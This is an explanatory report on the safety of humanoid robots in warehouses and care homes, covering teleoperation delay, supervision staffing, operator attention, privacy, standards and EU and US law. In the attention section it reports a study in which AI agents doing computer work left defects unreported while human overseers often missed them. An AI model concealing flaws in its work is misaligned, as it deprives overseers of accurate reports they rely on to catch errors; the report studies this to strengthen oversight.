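In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten volunteers steer a simulated wheeled robot along a route with a joystick, with delays from zero to 500 milliseconds. The volunteers slowed down and strayed further from the route as the delay grew, and both changes first became statistically significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

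The team suggests a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, but this is too long for work near people. At roughly that delay, the volunteers stopped slowing down further and their brain activity levelled off, which the team interprets as the limit of their ability to compensate. Their accuracy had already suffered at shorter delays. The volunteers were also young, and they were steering a wheeled robot, which is easier than handing someone a cup.

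A remotely operated robot needs the same limits on speed and force as an autonomous one. It also has to reach a stable state by itself if the connection fails.

### How many robots one person can help

Remote help saves labour only if each operator can look after several robots. If each robot needs three minutes of help four times an hour, it takes up 12 minutes of an operator's hour. Five robots would therefore fill the hour, even if no two ever needed help at once.

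In practice, robots will sometimes request help at the same time, and a queue will form well before one operator is supervising five of them. The table assumes that each robot works for an average of 12 minutes between requests, that requests come at random and vary in length, and that the operator handles one at a time.

| Robots | Help needed, as share of operator's time | Average wait for help | Share of time each robot is stopped |
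|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.6 min | 23% |
| 3 | 60% | 1.4 min | 27% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.4 min | 31% |
| 5 | 100% | 3.7 min | 36% |
| 8 | 160% | 9.8 min | 52% |

The operator of five robots still gets some breaks, but only because robots that are already waiting can't get into more trouble.

A warehouse loses some output during a wait of nearly four minutes, but the same wait would be unacceptable for a resident whom a robot was holding half off a bed. Care providers would have to plan for the longest wait rather than the average, or keep a carer in the room.

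Real robots may need much less help than in this example. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how long a person had to intervene while one robot practised four tasks. The person intervened for 21 seconds in about 41 minutes on one task, and for 42 seconds in 23 minutes on the most demanding. Ten such robots would take up between 8.5% and 31% of one operator's time, but according to the paper, these averages don't limit how many alerts could come at once or how long the waits could be.

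*HELP* (2026) describes a set-up in which two people supervise 12 robots in training. One operates robots remotely. The other watches from the floor, resets the tasks and presses a key when the remote operator needs to take over a robot. A predictive model can also trigger a takeover. The person on the floor matters because a remote operator can't pick up a dropped object that has rolled out of the robot's reach.

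Waymo's figures imply about 43 cars per agent. If all the cars were on the road, each could use at most 1.4 minutes of an agent's time per hour on average. Nobody outside the industry can check how much help the cars need. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven American operators of self-driving vehicles how often remote staff step in, and none would disclose it. A buyer of humanoids should ask for the same figure, because it determines the cost of supervision and the length of the queue for help.

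### Attention, trust and takeover

The staffing calculation assumes that supervisors notice when something is wrong. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from aviation, driving and office software, so it is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes people make than to how often they would make them with humanoids.

People find it hard to watch for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and more than 25% after that.

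Reliable automation can make this worse, because people stop checking it. Psychologists call this complacency. A related habit, automation bias, is accepting a machine's answer over other evidence. In a 1993 experiment led by Raja Parasuraman, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system managed the engines. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four fifths when it varied.

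*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who oversaw AI agents doing computer work. Some tasks contained a defect that the agent did not report. When such a task immediately followed an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Participants often stayed confident after missing a defect. These samples are small, but a robot's visible mistake may keep its supervisor alert only briefly.

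One remedy is to plant harmless test faults, much as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Better displays may also help. *Attune* (2026), which presents a tool for studying robot operators' attention, cites evidence that poor interfaces overload operators and draw their attention to the wrong things.

Supervisors' experience affects when they step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Novices intervened earlier, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to a wall, while more experienced people gave it time to solve the problem itself. Waiting avoids needless interruptions in a tunnel, but intervening early would be safer near a care-home resident. Operators who move from warehouse to care work may therefore need to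 learn to step in sooner. The study could not test for lapses of attention, because all the participants knew that the robot was likely to get stuck within minutes.

Supervisors would have much less need to watch a robot constantly if it called for help in time, but robots are not yet good at detecting that they are about to fail. *EgoOddball* (2026) examines failure detectors that use a robot's cameras and concludes that useful early warning remains unconfirmed.

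People need time to understand a situation, even after a clear request for help. In a 2017 driving-simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control after a non-urgent request from the car. A remote operator who has just been helping a robot in another building may need at least as long. A robot that relies on human help should therefore be able to stay safe for at least half a minute after requesting it.

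### Warehouse workers and care staff

Supervision is easier to organise in a warehouse. Staff are trained, they can see the robot's area, and managers can give everyone the right to stop it. Workers also need protection from blame for lost output, or they will hesitate to use that right. Koetsier describes the stop pendant from FORT Robotics as a tool for a human manager, but the person nearest the robot may be a packer without one. Fixed stop buttons along the aisle would let either of them stop the robot.

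A robot's call for help takes care staff away from residents. The best figures on this come from simulations of wheeled hospital delivery robots, which need people to load, receive and clean them. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) replayed 33,079 real transport requests from a German hospital. Under a dispatch rule that took staff time into account and tried to minimise delays, 46% of robot trips still began when every porter was busy. Sending robots only when someone was free to help halved the calls to staff and reduced delays, mostly because the hospital used the robots less.

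In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), the staff time needed to support the robots rose from about 29 minutes a day with one robot to between 96 and 100 with four, on a scale adjusted for hospital size. In both simulations, people alone delivered with less delay than people and robots together. These results depend on assumed handling times, but a care home should expect the same problem. A humanoid that can load its own tray would need help less often, though each request might be more urgent.

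Many residents can't supervise a robot. Someone underneath a fallen robot may not be able to reach the stop button, and someone with dementia may not know what it does. A provider could connect the robot's stop function to the call pendants many residents already wear. But if a frightened resident pressed the pendant during a lift, the robot would have to lower them in a controlled way instead of stopping.

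Night shifts are the hardest to supervise, because few carers are awake and a remote operator can act physically only through the robot. The operator can call an ambulance or talk to a resident who has fallen, but if the robot has failed, somebody still has to walk to the room. Brendan Englot, a professor of mechanical engineering, told ConsumerAffairs that home robots still need a human "co-pilot" (*Robots will play a growing role in elder care, experts say*).

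### A stranger's view of the home

A remote operator has to see into someone's home to help. An Expert controlling NEO sees through the robot's cameras and, according to BGR, hears through its microphones.

1X has announced several controls. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* reports that an operator can't take over without the owner's approval, and that light rings on the robot's head change colour while an operator is active. Ynetnews' *NEO* adds that owners can set hours for remote control, close off rooms to operators and have the company blur people in the video. Owners can also opt out of 1X using their data to improve the robot, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*.

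These are useful protections for a healthy owner who wants the laundry folded, but each has a cost in eldercare:

| Control | Problem in eldercare |
|---|---|
| Set hours | The robot may need help at three in the morning |
| Closed rooms | Bedrooms and bathrooms are where residents most need help |
| Blurred people | The operator may not see a hand in the way or a face in pain |
| Owner's approval | The owner may be a relative or the care home, not the resident |
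| Coloured lights | A resident with dementia may not know what they mean |

1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, presents privacy as a sliding scale on which NEO works better the more data its owner shares, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. A person who can't get out of bed without help is much less free to refuse to share data than someone who only wants help with vacuuming. Visitors, room-mates and paid carers also appear in the pictures without having chosen to.

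The Robot Report has suggested going further and stationing humanoids in homes and eldercare facilities for remote workers to operate. This has a safety advantage because people are better than today's models at making sense of a kitchen. However, it would also let operators see into residents' living spaces all the time instead of occasionally. A sensible compromise would limit remote operators to tasks such as laundry and dishes in shared rooms, and leave help with washing and dressing to people who are physically present.

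### Training and accountability

An operator who can move a robot's arms near a frail person needs screening and training as well as skill with a headset. Waymo requires its agents to hold a driving licence and checks their driving history, criminal record, drug use, colour vision and spatial recognition. It reserves work after collisions for a specially certified American team. A comparable programme for care robots would add basic training in safe handling, dementia and consent, and practice with delayed video and sudden failures.

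Even a trained operator's commands need checking. All seven companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The companies also set their own limits for delay. The office's *remote assistance investigation report* (2026) argues that a vehicle with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote help than one with a human backup. By the same reasoning, a robot alone with a resident at night needs stricter safeguards than one with a carer beside it.

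The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that regulators should judge the vehicle and its remote assistant as one system (*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, 2026). He also accuses the industry of putting off the question of who is accountable.

A fatal crash in Arizona shows that blame can fall on the person with the least control over the design. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed the system to rely on the driver in an emergency. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

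A carer who supervises a robot between other duties could end up in the same position. To prevent this, the employer and the maker should agree before the robot arrives on who is responsible for its design, its remote operators and the number of staff on duty. The robot also needs to record who or what was in control at every moment, the delay on the link and any unanswered requests for help. Without this record, investigators may be unable to distinguish an operator's mistake from delayed video or a fault in the robot.

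## What do the safety standards cover, and what do they leave out?

A published standard setting out what a safe humanoid has to do could help makers, employers and remote operators agree on who is responsible for what. Such standards exist for robot arms and driverless trucks, but not for walking robots. ISO is drafting one for walking robots in workplaces, but it will not apply in care homes or private homes.

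### How standards work

A safety standard is a document in which experts agree on what a product must do and how to check that it does. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical equipment, publish most of the international standards for robots. Their members are national bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany, which send experts to working groups and vote on the drafts.

Many of these experts work for companies whose products the standard will cover. People from Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and the American trade association A3 lead the group writing the standard for walking robots, according to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*. They know how the machines fail, but their employers will have to pay for whatever the standard requires.

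Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, though a court or inspector may use one to judge what a careful maker would have done. Under EU law, once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker can still meet those requirements in another way.

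Machine safety standards form three layers. ISO 12100 sets out how to assess the risks of any machine. A middle layer deals with single topics, such as emergency stops (ISO 13850) or the dependability of safety functions (ISO 13849-1). The most specific standards, called type C, each apply all this to one kind of machine. Without a type C standard, a maker has to work out which requirements apply and prove that its own solutions are good enough. Prather and Keller warn against picking convenient parts from standards for other machines.

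### Why walking robots fell between the standards

BSI's notice of a proposed standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, explains why ISO's existing standards don't suit a walking robot in a warehouse. The table also includes the IEC's medical standards and an American standard for mobile robots.

| Standard | Covers | Problem for a walking warehouse robot |
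|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 (2025) | industrial robots and their installation | leaves out the risks of moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | driverless industrial trucks | excludes robots that have to balance |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | personal care robots | excludes industrial robots |
| IEC 80601 series | medical equipment, including some robots | applies only to medical uses |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08-1 | industrial mobile robots in the United States | doesn't exclude legs, but has no test of active balance |

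The American standard comes closest to addressing stability. It requires a robot to remain stable as it travels, but Prather and Keller point out that it covers only one cause of tipping, a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. The standards body ANSI reaffirmed the standard in 2026 without technical changes, so its requirements still date from 2020.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is far more detailed than the previous one. Its two parts grew from 122 pages to 318, by Robot Today's count. It also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because the same arm may be safe when it hands someone a sponge and dangerous when it hands them a knife. The new edition still assumes the robot's base will not fall over.

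The standard that applies to a general-purpose robot can also change when its job changes. A humanoid that stacks crates is an industrial robot. If it carries laundry past care-home residents, it becomes a personal care robot under ISO 13482, which covers physical contact with people (ISO, 2014). If its maker sells it for rehabilitation exercises, it may count as a medical device, which ISO 13482 excludes.

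For elder support, Prather and Keller recommend building on ISO 13482 and IEC 80601-2-77. The IEC reference is probably a mistake, because that standard covers robotic surgical equipment. The next standard in the series, IEC 80601-2-78, is a much better match because it covers medical robots that help people with impaired movement, for instance in rehabilitation.

ISO 13482 applies to a walking robot in a care home, but it gives little guidance on the risk that the robot will fall. It requires designers to minimise the risk of overturning and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. A wheelchair doesn't have to balance actively or take a step to stay upright, so those tests can't show how a biped would respond to a shove.

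### The draft standard for robots that balance

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels, but not a humanoid on a stable wheeled base. According to Robot Today, the working group deliberately avoided the word "humanoid". This is sensible because the danger comes from the need to balance, whatever the robot's shape.

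Robot Today reports that the draft treats falling as a hazard in its own right, together with the dropped loads and battery fires that a fall can cause. Novanta, a robot component supplier that takes part in the working group, explains in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group's experts debate the wording for several days at a time and that smaller groups refine it between meetings. Werner reports in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* that 40 to 50 experts attended one meeting in Barcelona.

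The scope in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* leaves out several uses that matter for humanoids:

| Outside the scope | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Places that are not industrial workplaces closed or restricted to the public | Care-home corridors and private homes are not covered |
| Robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control | A fully teleoperated humanoid is not covered, even in a warehouse |
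| Hazards of freezers and extreme climates | A cold store needs extra safety work |
| Hazards related to special hygiene requirements | So may a food plant |
| Installation at a particular site | This has to wait for a separate Part 2 |

The lack of a Part 2 will affect warehouses most. Part 1 can specify how a robot should stop, but the safety of that stop also depends on the aisle's width, its blind corners and the people who use it. Until Part 2 exists, installers will have to assess these without a dedicated standard.

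Many descriptions of the project are out of date. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (2025) listed it as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, meaning the committee's national bodies were reviewing it. It still needed a wider round of comments and votes before publication.

Humanoids may start working outside safety cages before the standard is published. Novanta gives a three-year timeline that started in July 2025, so the standard would appear around July 2028. Robot Today expected it in 2026 or 2027, but 2026 is no longer realistic given how many steps remained in June. In October, Koetsier (2026) predicted in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that humanoids would start working outside their cages within 18 months, or by April 2028. Agility plans to make Digit 5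 generally available at the end of 2027.

Europe is also preparing to adopt the standard. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* gives 9 January 2026 as the start of that project. Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), links the planned European version to the EU's Machinery Regulation but does not mark it as harmonised, meaning cited in the Official Journal. A maker that follows the draft therefore gets no legal presumption of safety.

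For now, American makers can use R15.108, a technical report on robots that balance on legs or wheels. Robot Today describes it as a method for analysing hazards, including falls. Technical reports contain guidance rather than requirements, so a maker can follow this one fully without showing that its robot meets any particular level of safety.

### How specific should the rules be?

People involved in standards disagree about how much detail a standard for humanoids needs. Novanta says the ISO group wants to define safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them, so that the rules don't hold back new kinds of AI control. Prather and Keller think many existing robot standards are already too vague. They complain that the requirements for detecting people near collaborative robots don't set a target success rate.

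The two aims are compatible if the standard sets numerical requirements for a robot's performance rather than its design. For example, it could require a robot to stay upright after a push of a certain strength, whether a learned policy or a conventional program controls its balance. But nobody has yet agreed on how strong the push should be, what floor to test on, or what counts as a pass.

Prather and Keller also argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance. They propose measuring how often a robot succeeds at a given movement under given conditions, and adding SOTIF, the car industry's approach to hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Manufacturers would still need hourly failure rates for motors and sensors, so these methods would supplement the existing tests.

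### What the IEEE study group recommends

More than 60 people worked on *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, meeting for over a year, according to The Robot Report. They focused on classification, stability and human-robot interaction.

On classification, the group declined to define a humanoid at all. It proposes grading every robot by what it can do, how it behaves and where it works. One of its example scales describes what a robot does after an emergency stop, fault or loss of power:

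| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything at once |
| 1 | Uses brakes to absorb its movement |
| 2 | Curls up to take less space and cover dangerous parts, whatever is around it |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state |
| 3-1 | Does the same with reserve power if the main supply fails |
| 4 | Always moves so that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby |

This scale would be useful to buyers because it shows what they can't learn from the claim that a robot "has an emergency stop." The group's example of Level 4 is a robot that always holds a pose from which it would collapse away from people. That level may be unattainable in many places, since a robot in a corridor with a person on each side has no safe direction to fall.

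Another scale grades the people a robot encounters. Trained workers are at level 2, untrained people at level 3, and children, older people and patients at level 4. A robot approved for a warehouse would therefore have to qualify for two more levels before it could work in a care home.

The group outlines six kinds of stability test: standing still while someone pushes or pulls the robot, walking on uneven ground, carrying loads, handling objects, recovering from a fall, and touching or guiding a person. Testers would record results such as the hardest push the robot withstood, how often it fell and how hard it landed. Regulators could then require better results in public places than in factories.

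None of these tests is a published standard for humanoids yet. The standards organisation ASTM has a subcommittee working on legged robots and has published more than 20 test methods for emergency-response robots, many of which could be adapted. A five-year European project, EUROBench, also developed tests of balance and whole-body movement, but none was part of a standard when the group reported in 2025.

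Prather and Keller acknowledge that good test results don't prove a robot will do well at work. A humanoid can combine tasks in more ways than anyone can test, such as turning with a heavy tote while a colleague squeezes past. They therefore want robots to measure their own stability during use and switch to a safer mode when their stability drops.

They also sketch a way to keep people clear of a possible fall. The robot would stop stepping whenever someone entered a zone around it. The zone's radius would equal the robot's height, and the zone would be stretched in the direction the robot was moving. For a robot of average height, it would be almost 3.3 m across and cover more than 8 m². This is an illustration, not a proposed rule, and the zone covers only the fall, so the stopping distance could be larger.

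The evidence on human-robot interaction is more limited. The group collected 50 survey responses from experts and laypeople, and one member interviewed 12 Americans who were not engineers. Survey respondents most often said that a human appearance leads people to overestimate a robot, including how safe it is to stand nearby. But the interviewees wanted care robots to look more human and to move their arms and hands in a way that shows empathy.

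A standard for care robots would have to deal with this conflict. The group suggests training and warning signs, which suit warehouse staff better than residents with dementia. HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* describes a newer working group that is still collecting expert opinions as it develops terms and specifications for social behaviour such as distance, touch, gaze and tone of voice.

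Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* calls stability the top safety concern. It proposes that ASTM, IEEE and the American measurement institute NIST lead on how to measure stability, while ISO and ANSI develop rules for how robots should behave. The risk is that the safety rules will be written before there are agreed measurements for them to refer to.

### The revision of ISO 13482

ISO is also revising its standard for personal care robots for the first time in 12 years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, criticises the new version, which was close to final approval in May. Lee argues that safety in a home depends on how the robot and the person affect each other. For instance, a robot might step aside for a resident with a walking frame, who hesitates and turns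 the same way. Each movement could be harmless alone but together cause a collision or a fall.

Lee says the revision recognises such hazards but includes no binding limits, test methods or means of enforcement for them. Some of these three complaints are more convincing than others.

Enforcement is the job of regulators and courts. ISO has no power to punish anyone, so the lack of enforcement is not really a fault of the standard.

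The complaint about tests is partly right. A separate technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1, describes safety tests for personal care robots and labels some of them as suitable for every type. But according to BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods*, the maker decides which tests to use and how demanding to make them, based on its own risk assessment. Two makers could therefore test similar robots in different ways, and a care home couldn't compare the results. ISO's companion guide, ISO/TR 23482-2, helps designers apply the standard but still leaves these choices to the maker.

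Lee's complaint about limits is the most serious. Some events are predictable enough to test now, although a committee could reasonably object that homes vary too much for fixed numbers and that a bad number might remain in force for another 12 years. A care robot will sooner or later encounter a person lying on the floor, and a resident will grab it for support. A standard could set a minimum rate for detecting people on the floor and a minimum pulling force that the robot must withstand.

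Lee also asks whose way of walking should count as normal, and reports an argument that the working groups don't systematically include older people. Existing standards already reflect such choices, including the walking speed of 1.6 m/s and the contact limits based largely on healthy adults. Including older people and carers in the working groups would make the people most at risk harder to overlook, though it would not settle what the numbers should be.

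Other ISO drafts could help close the gaps between settings. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes a working draft of requirements common to industrial robots and service robots, which can serve people of any age or ability. ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets* (2026) covers the quality, security and privacy of the data used to train and test humanoids. Better data could reduce learned models' mistakes, but requiring good data does not limit how often a robot may fail to detect a person.

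### China's approach

China has gone further than anyone else in planning standards specifically for humanoids. In February 2026 its industry ministry presented a framework called HEIS, which more than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped to develop. According to Robot Today, it has six parts:

- shared terms and a five-level scale of robot intelligence
- AI models and their training data
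- limbs and components
- complete robots, including their balance and the average time between failures
- safety and ethics
- uses such as manufacturing, healthcare and eldercare

This is closer to a plan for a set of standards than to the complete national standard that Robot Today describes. In August the same ministry published a draft guideline that proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The public could comment until 23 September. The draft covers ways to test and grade robots, and would require work on ethics and social impact. Many of the detailed requirements therefore still have to be written and agreed.

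The draft also proposes a unique identifier for each humanoid. Xinhua doesn't explain how the identifier would work, but it could help investigators link an accident to other robots with the same parts or software, as a vehicle identification number does for cars.

China is deploying robots without waiting for these standards. In June the ministry and the regulator of state-owned assets started a programme to bring humanoids into regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026, with the capacity to deploy them on a scale of ten thousand units.

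According to Robot Today, China and the West take fundamentally different approaches. HEIS would give a robot an intelligence grade that applies wherever it works, while ISO 10218 and its American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06, require an assessment of each application. A Chinese robot's level 3 grade would not count in an American warehouse, where the company installing the robot would have to assess its task and surroundings from the beginning.

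The Western approach of assessing each application separately is sounder for safety. A more intelligent robot is not necessarily less likely to fall, and a robot that is safe around trained workers may be dangerous around frail residents. But this approach is expensive for a general-purpose machine, since a care home that wanted a humanoid to do ten jobs might need ten assessments.

The contrast is also less sharp because HEIS has a part on particular uses and ISO 25785 will have separate parts for the robot and its installation. A workable system would test each model once for what stays the same, such as stopping and resistance to falls, and then check what changes with each new task and site.

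### Main hazards and gaps

| Hazard | Relevant standard | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Robot falls in a warehouse | ISO 25785-1 (draft); R15.108 as guidance | No agreed test or pass mark |
| Robot falls in a care home | ISO 13482 | No test for a robot that balances by stepping |
| Robot stops too late | ISO 13855 | Assumes that the stop succeeds |
| Arm hits or squeezes someone | ISO 10218-2 | Limits suit arms on a stable base and healthy adults |
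| AI misses a person | ISO/IEC TS 22440, on AI in safety functions | No agreed detection rate for humanoids |
| Robot drops a resident | ISO 13482, or IEC 80601-2-78 for some medical robots | No specific rules for lifting while balancing |
| Remote operator makes a mistake | ISO 25785-1, if the robot is partly autonomous | Leaves out fully teleoperated robots |
| Intruder takes control | ISO 10218 and ANSI/A3 R15.06 | Both are for industrial robots |
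| Person trusts the robot too much | HRI4Humanoids specifications (in development) | No agreed limits on appearance or behaviour |

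## What does the law require of makers, employers and care providers?

Standards are voluntary, but a company that sells or uses a dangerous robot can break the law even where no standard exists. Neither the EU nor the United States has a safety law specifically for humanoids, so older laws on machines, workplaces, medical devices and compensation apply. The EU requires more of makers before a sale, while the United States relies more on inspections and lawsuits after something has gone wrong.

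Several EU laws are about to change, and many web pages still give dates that the EU moved in July 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive, for products first marketed from that day |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, including security updates |
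| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in products such as medical devices; new AI requirements for machinery |

### What makers must do in the EU

The main law for makers is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. It covers warehouse robots and most care-home robots. It may not cover robots sold only for private homes, because it excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's laws on electrical and radio equipment. It is unclear whether a humanoid that folds laundry counts as a household appliance.

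A maker must assess the robot's risks, meet many safety requirements, keep the technical file for at least ten years and attach the CE mark. Two of the requirements are very hard for a walking robot to meet. It must be stable enough not to fall over, and a loss of power must not create a hazard or make it drop what it is holding.

The regulation does not ban walking robots outright. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the maker must come as close as possible. A maker could argue that no biped can stay up without power, but an inspector could reply that a wheeled robot can do the same job without the risk of falling when power is lost, at least on a flat floor.

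Makers can sell robots that work without barriers. An autonomous mobile machine must stay in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, and some machines will need both. The regulation sets no minimum detection rate. It requires makers to consider the psychological stress of sharing a space with a machine. Where relevant, they must also design robots with learned behaviour to signal their planned actions in a way people can understand.

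The rules on remote supervision will affect how companies run their fleets. A supervisor may only start an autonomous machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movements and working area, directly or by camera. The machine must not run if the supervisory function is off.

An operator who steers the robot's arms, as 1X's employees do with NEO, goes beyond this role. The robot would probably count as remote-controlled during that time, and would have to stop "automatically and immediately" if the operator lost control or a regular confirmation signal failed to arrive. A robot in mid-stride can't stop immediately, because it first has to finish its step. The regulation also directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, which is a problem for any plan to have someone watch a robot all day.

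Makers must protect safety software against accidental and deliberate changes, and the robot must record any intervention in that software. It must keep a log of its safety software versions for five years. If it has "self-evolving" behaviour, it must also keep data on its safety decisions for one year. Both logs are meant to let authorities check whether the robot meets the requirements. An injured person would need a different law to get them.

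### Which AI needs an outside check

Makers can assess most machines themselves, but the regulation requires an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, to assess a short list of products. Humanoids are not on the list, but safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" are. *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the European Commission on this law, confirm that a notified body must assess these functions.

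The notified body's check covers only the embedded learning system, not the machine around it, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). For Agility's Digit 5, a notified body might examine the AI that detects people, but not the model that moves the arms. A learned balance controller could also need a check if the maker defines staying upright as a safety function. Makers therefore have a reason to define their safety functions as narrowly as they can.

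The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Most AI models stop learning before they are sold, so if the term covers only models that keep learning, most humanoids would avoid the check. Intertek (2025), a testing company that could earn money from the extra tests, argues that a system's capability matters more than when it learns. That reading makes more sense for safety, because a network can fail to detect a person on the floor whether or not it is still learning.

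The Commission's official guide should help answer this, although it won't be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the cybersecurity chapter came out in provisional form in November 2026, while the drafts on AI safety functions still lacked full approval. Industry associations want to postpone the outside check until at least 24 months after the guide settles this. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposes any delay.

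Makers reasonably complain that guidance is missing. But the delay they want would last until late 2028 at the earliest, a year after Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available. With that delay, the first humanoids to work without barriers could reach European warehouses without any outside check of how well they detect people.

### Why the AI Act's oversight rule does not yet apply

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as managing risks, testing accuracy and keeping logs. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, overrule them, and stop them in a safe state. A stop button that only cuts the power would not meet this last requirement for a walking robot, because the robot could fall.

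Article 14 will not apply directly to most humanoids. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, exempts machinery from following the high-risk rules directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, notes that this change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

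A humanoid can still fall under the AI Act because of how it is used. If a care robot infers from a resident's face that she is sad or angry, that is emotion recognition, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Recognising pain or tiredness doesn't count as emotion recognition.

The change also leaves a gap in users' duties. Article 26 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it. The Commission does not have to carry this article over into the machinery rules, so a warehouse's duty to have competent people oversee its humanoids will have to come from workplace law.

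### Makers in the United States

No American agency has to approve a humanoid before its maker sells it, unless the robot is a medical device. For home robots, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls, and companies have 24 hours to report a defect that could create a substantial hazard. For warehouse robots, federal safety rules apply to the employer rather than the maker.

Neither of the robotics bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would limit how hard a robot may hit someone or how often it may fall. The American Security Robotics Act would stop federal agencies from buying or running ground robots, including humanoids, from China and other countries it treats as adversaries. The National Commission on Robotics Act would set up a body to advise on competitiveness.

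The AI LEAD Act, an older bill introduced in September 2025, would matter more to an injured person because it would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. Any of these bills that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### What employers must do

In the United States, OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on three general rules.

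The first is the general duty clause of the 1970 law that created OSHA, which requires employers to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. To enforce it, OSHA has to show that workers were exposed to a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it could seriously hurt someone, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. If the hazard is a falling humanoid, the makers' warnings would help OSHA show that it was recognised. Showing that there was a feasible way to reduce it is harder, although OSHA could point to a barrier or a wheeled robot.

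The guarding rule requires employers to protect workers from moving parts. Employers can use electronic safety devices instead of fences, so operating a humanoid without a fence isn't automatically illegal.

The lockout rule requires staff to isolate a machine from its energy sources and release or restrain any stored energy before servicing it. A humanoid stores energy just by standing, so seating it or hanging it from a frame is part of complying. The rule exempts small, routine tasks during production if other measures protect the worker. An employer might use this exception when workers pick up dropped totes, but would need to show that the robot can't restart or fall while they do.

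Breaking the lockout rule can be a crime if a worker dies. After a robot crushed Regina Elsea in Alabama, her employer, Ajin USA, pleaded guilty in 2020. A court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to her estate.

EU employers have broader duties on paper. A 1989 directive requires them to assess every workplace risk and consult their workers, and a 2009 directive requires them to choose suitable equipment, inspect it and train the people who use it. A CE mark on the robot doesn't replace the employer's risk assessment, because the maker can't know how wide the aisles are or who walks through them.

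An employer can also take on the maker's duties. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" counts as the manufacturer of the modified machine. Such a modification, which can be digital, is one that the maker did not plan and that creates or increases a risk that calls for new guards or for measures to keep the machine stable. A warehouse operator that installed another company's walking software on a robot could therefore count as its manufacturer. A private person who modifies their own robot for their own use is exempt.

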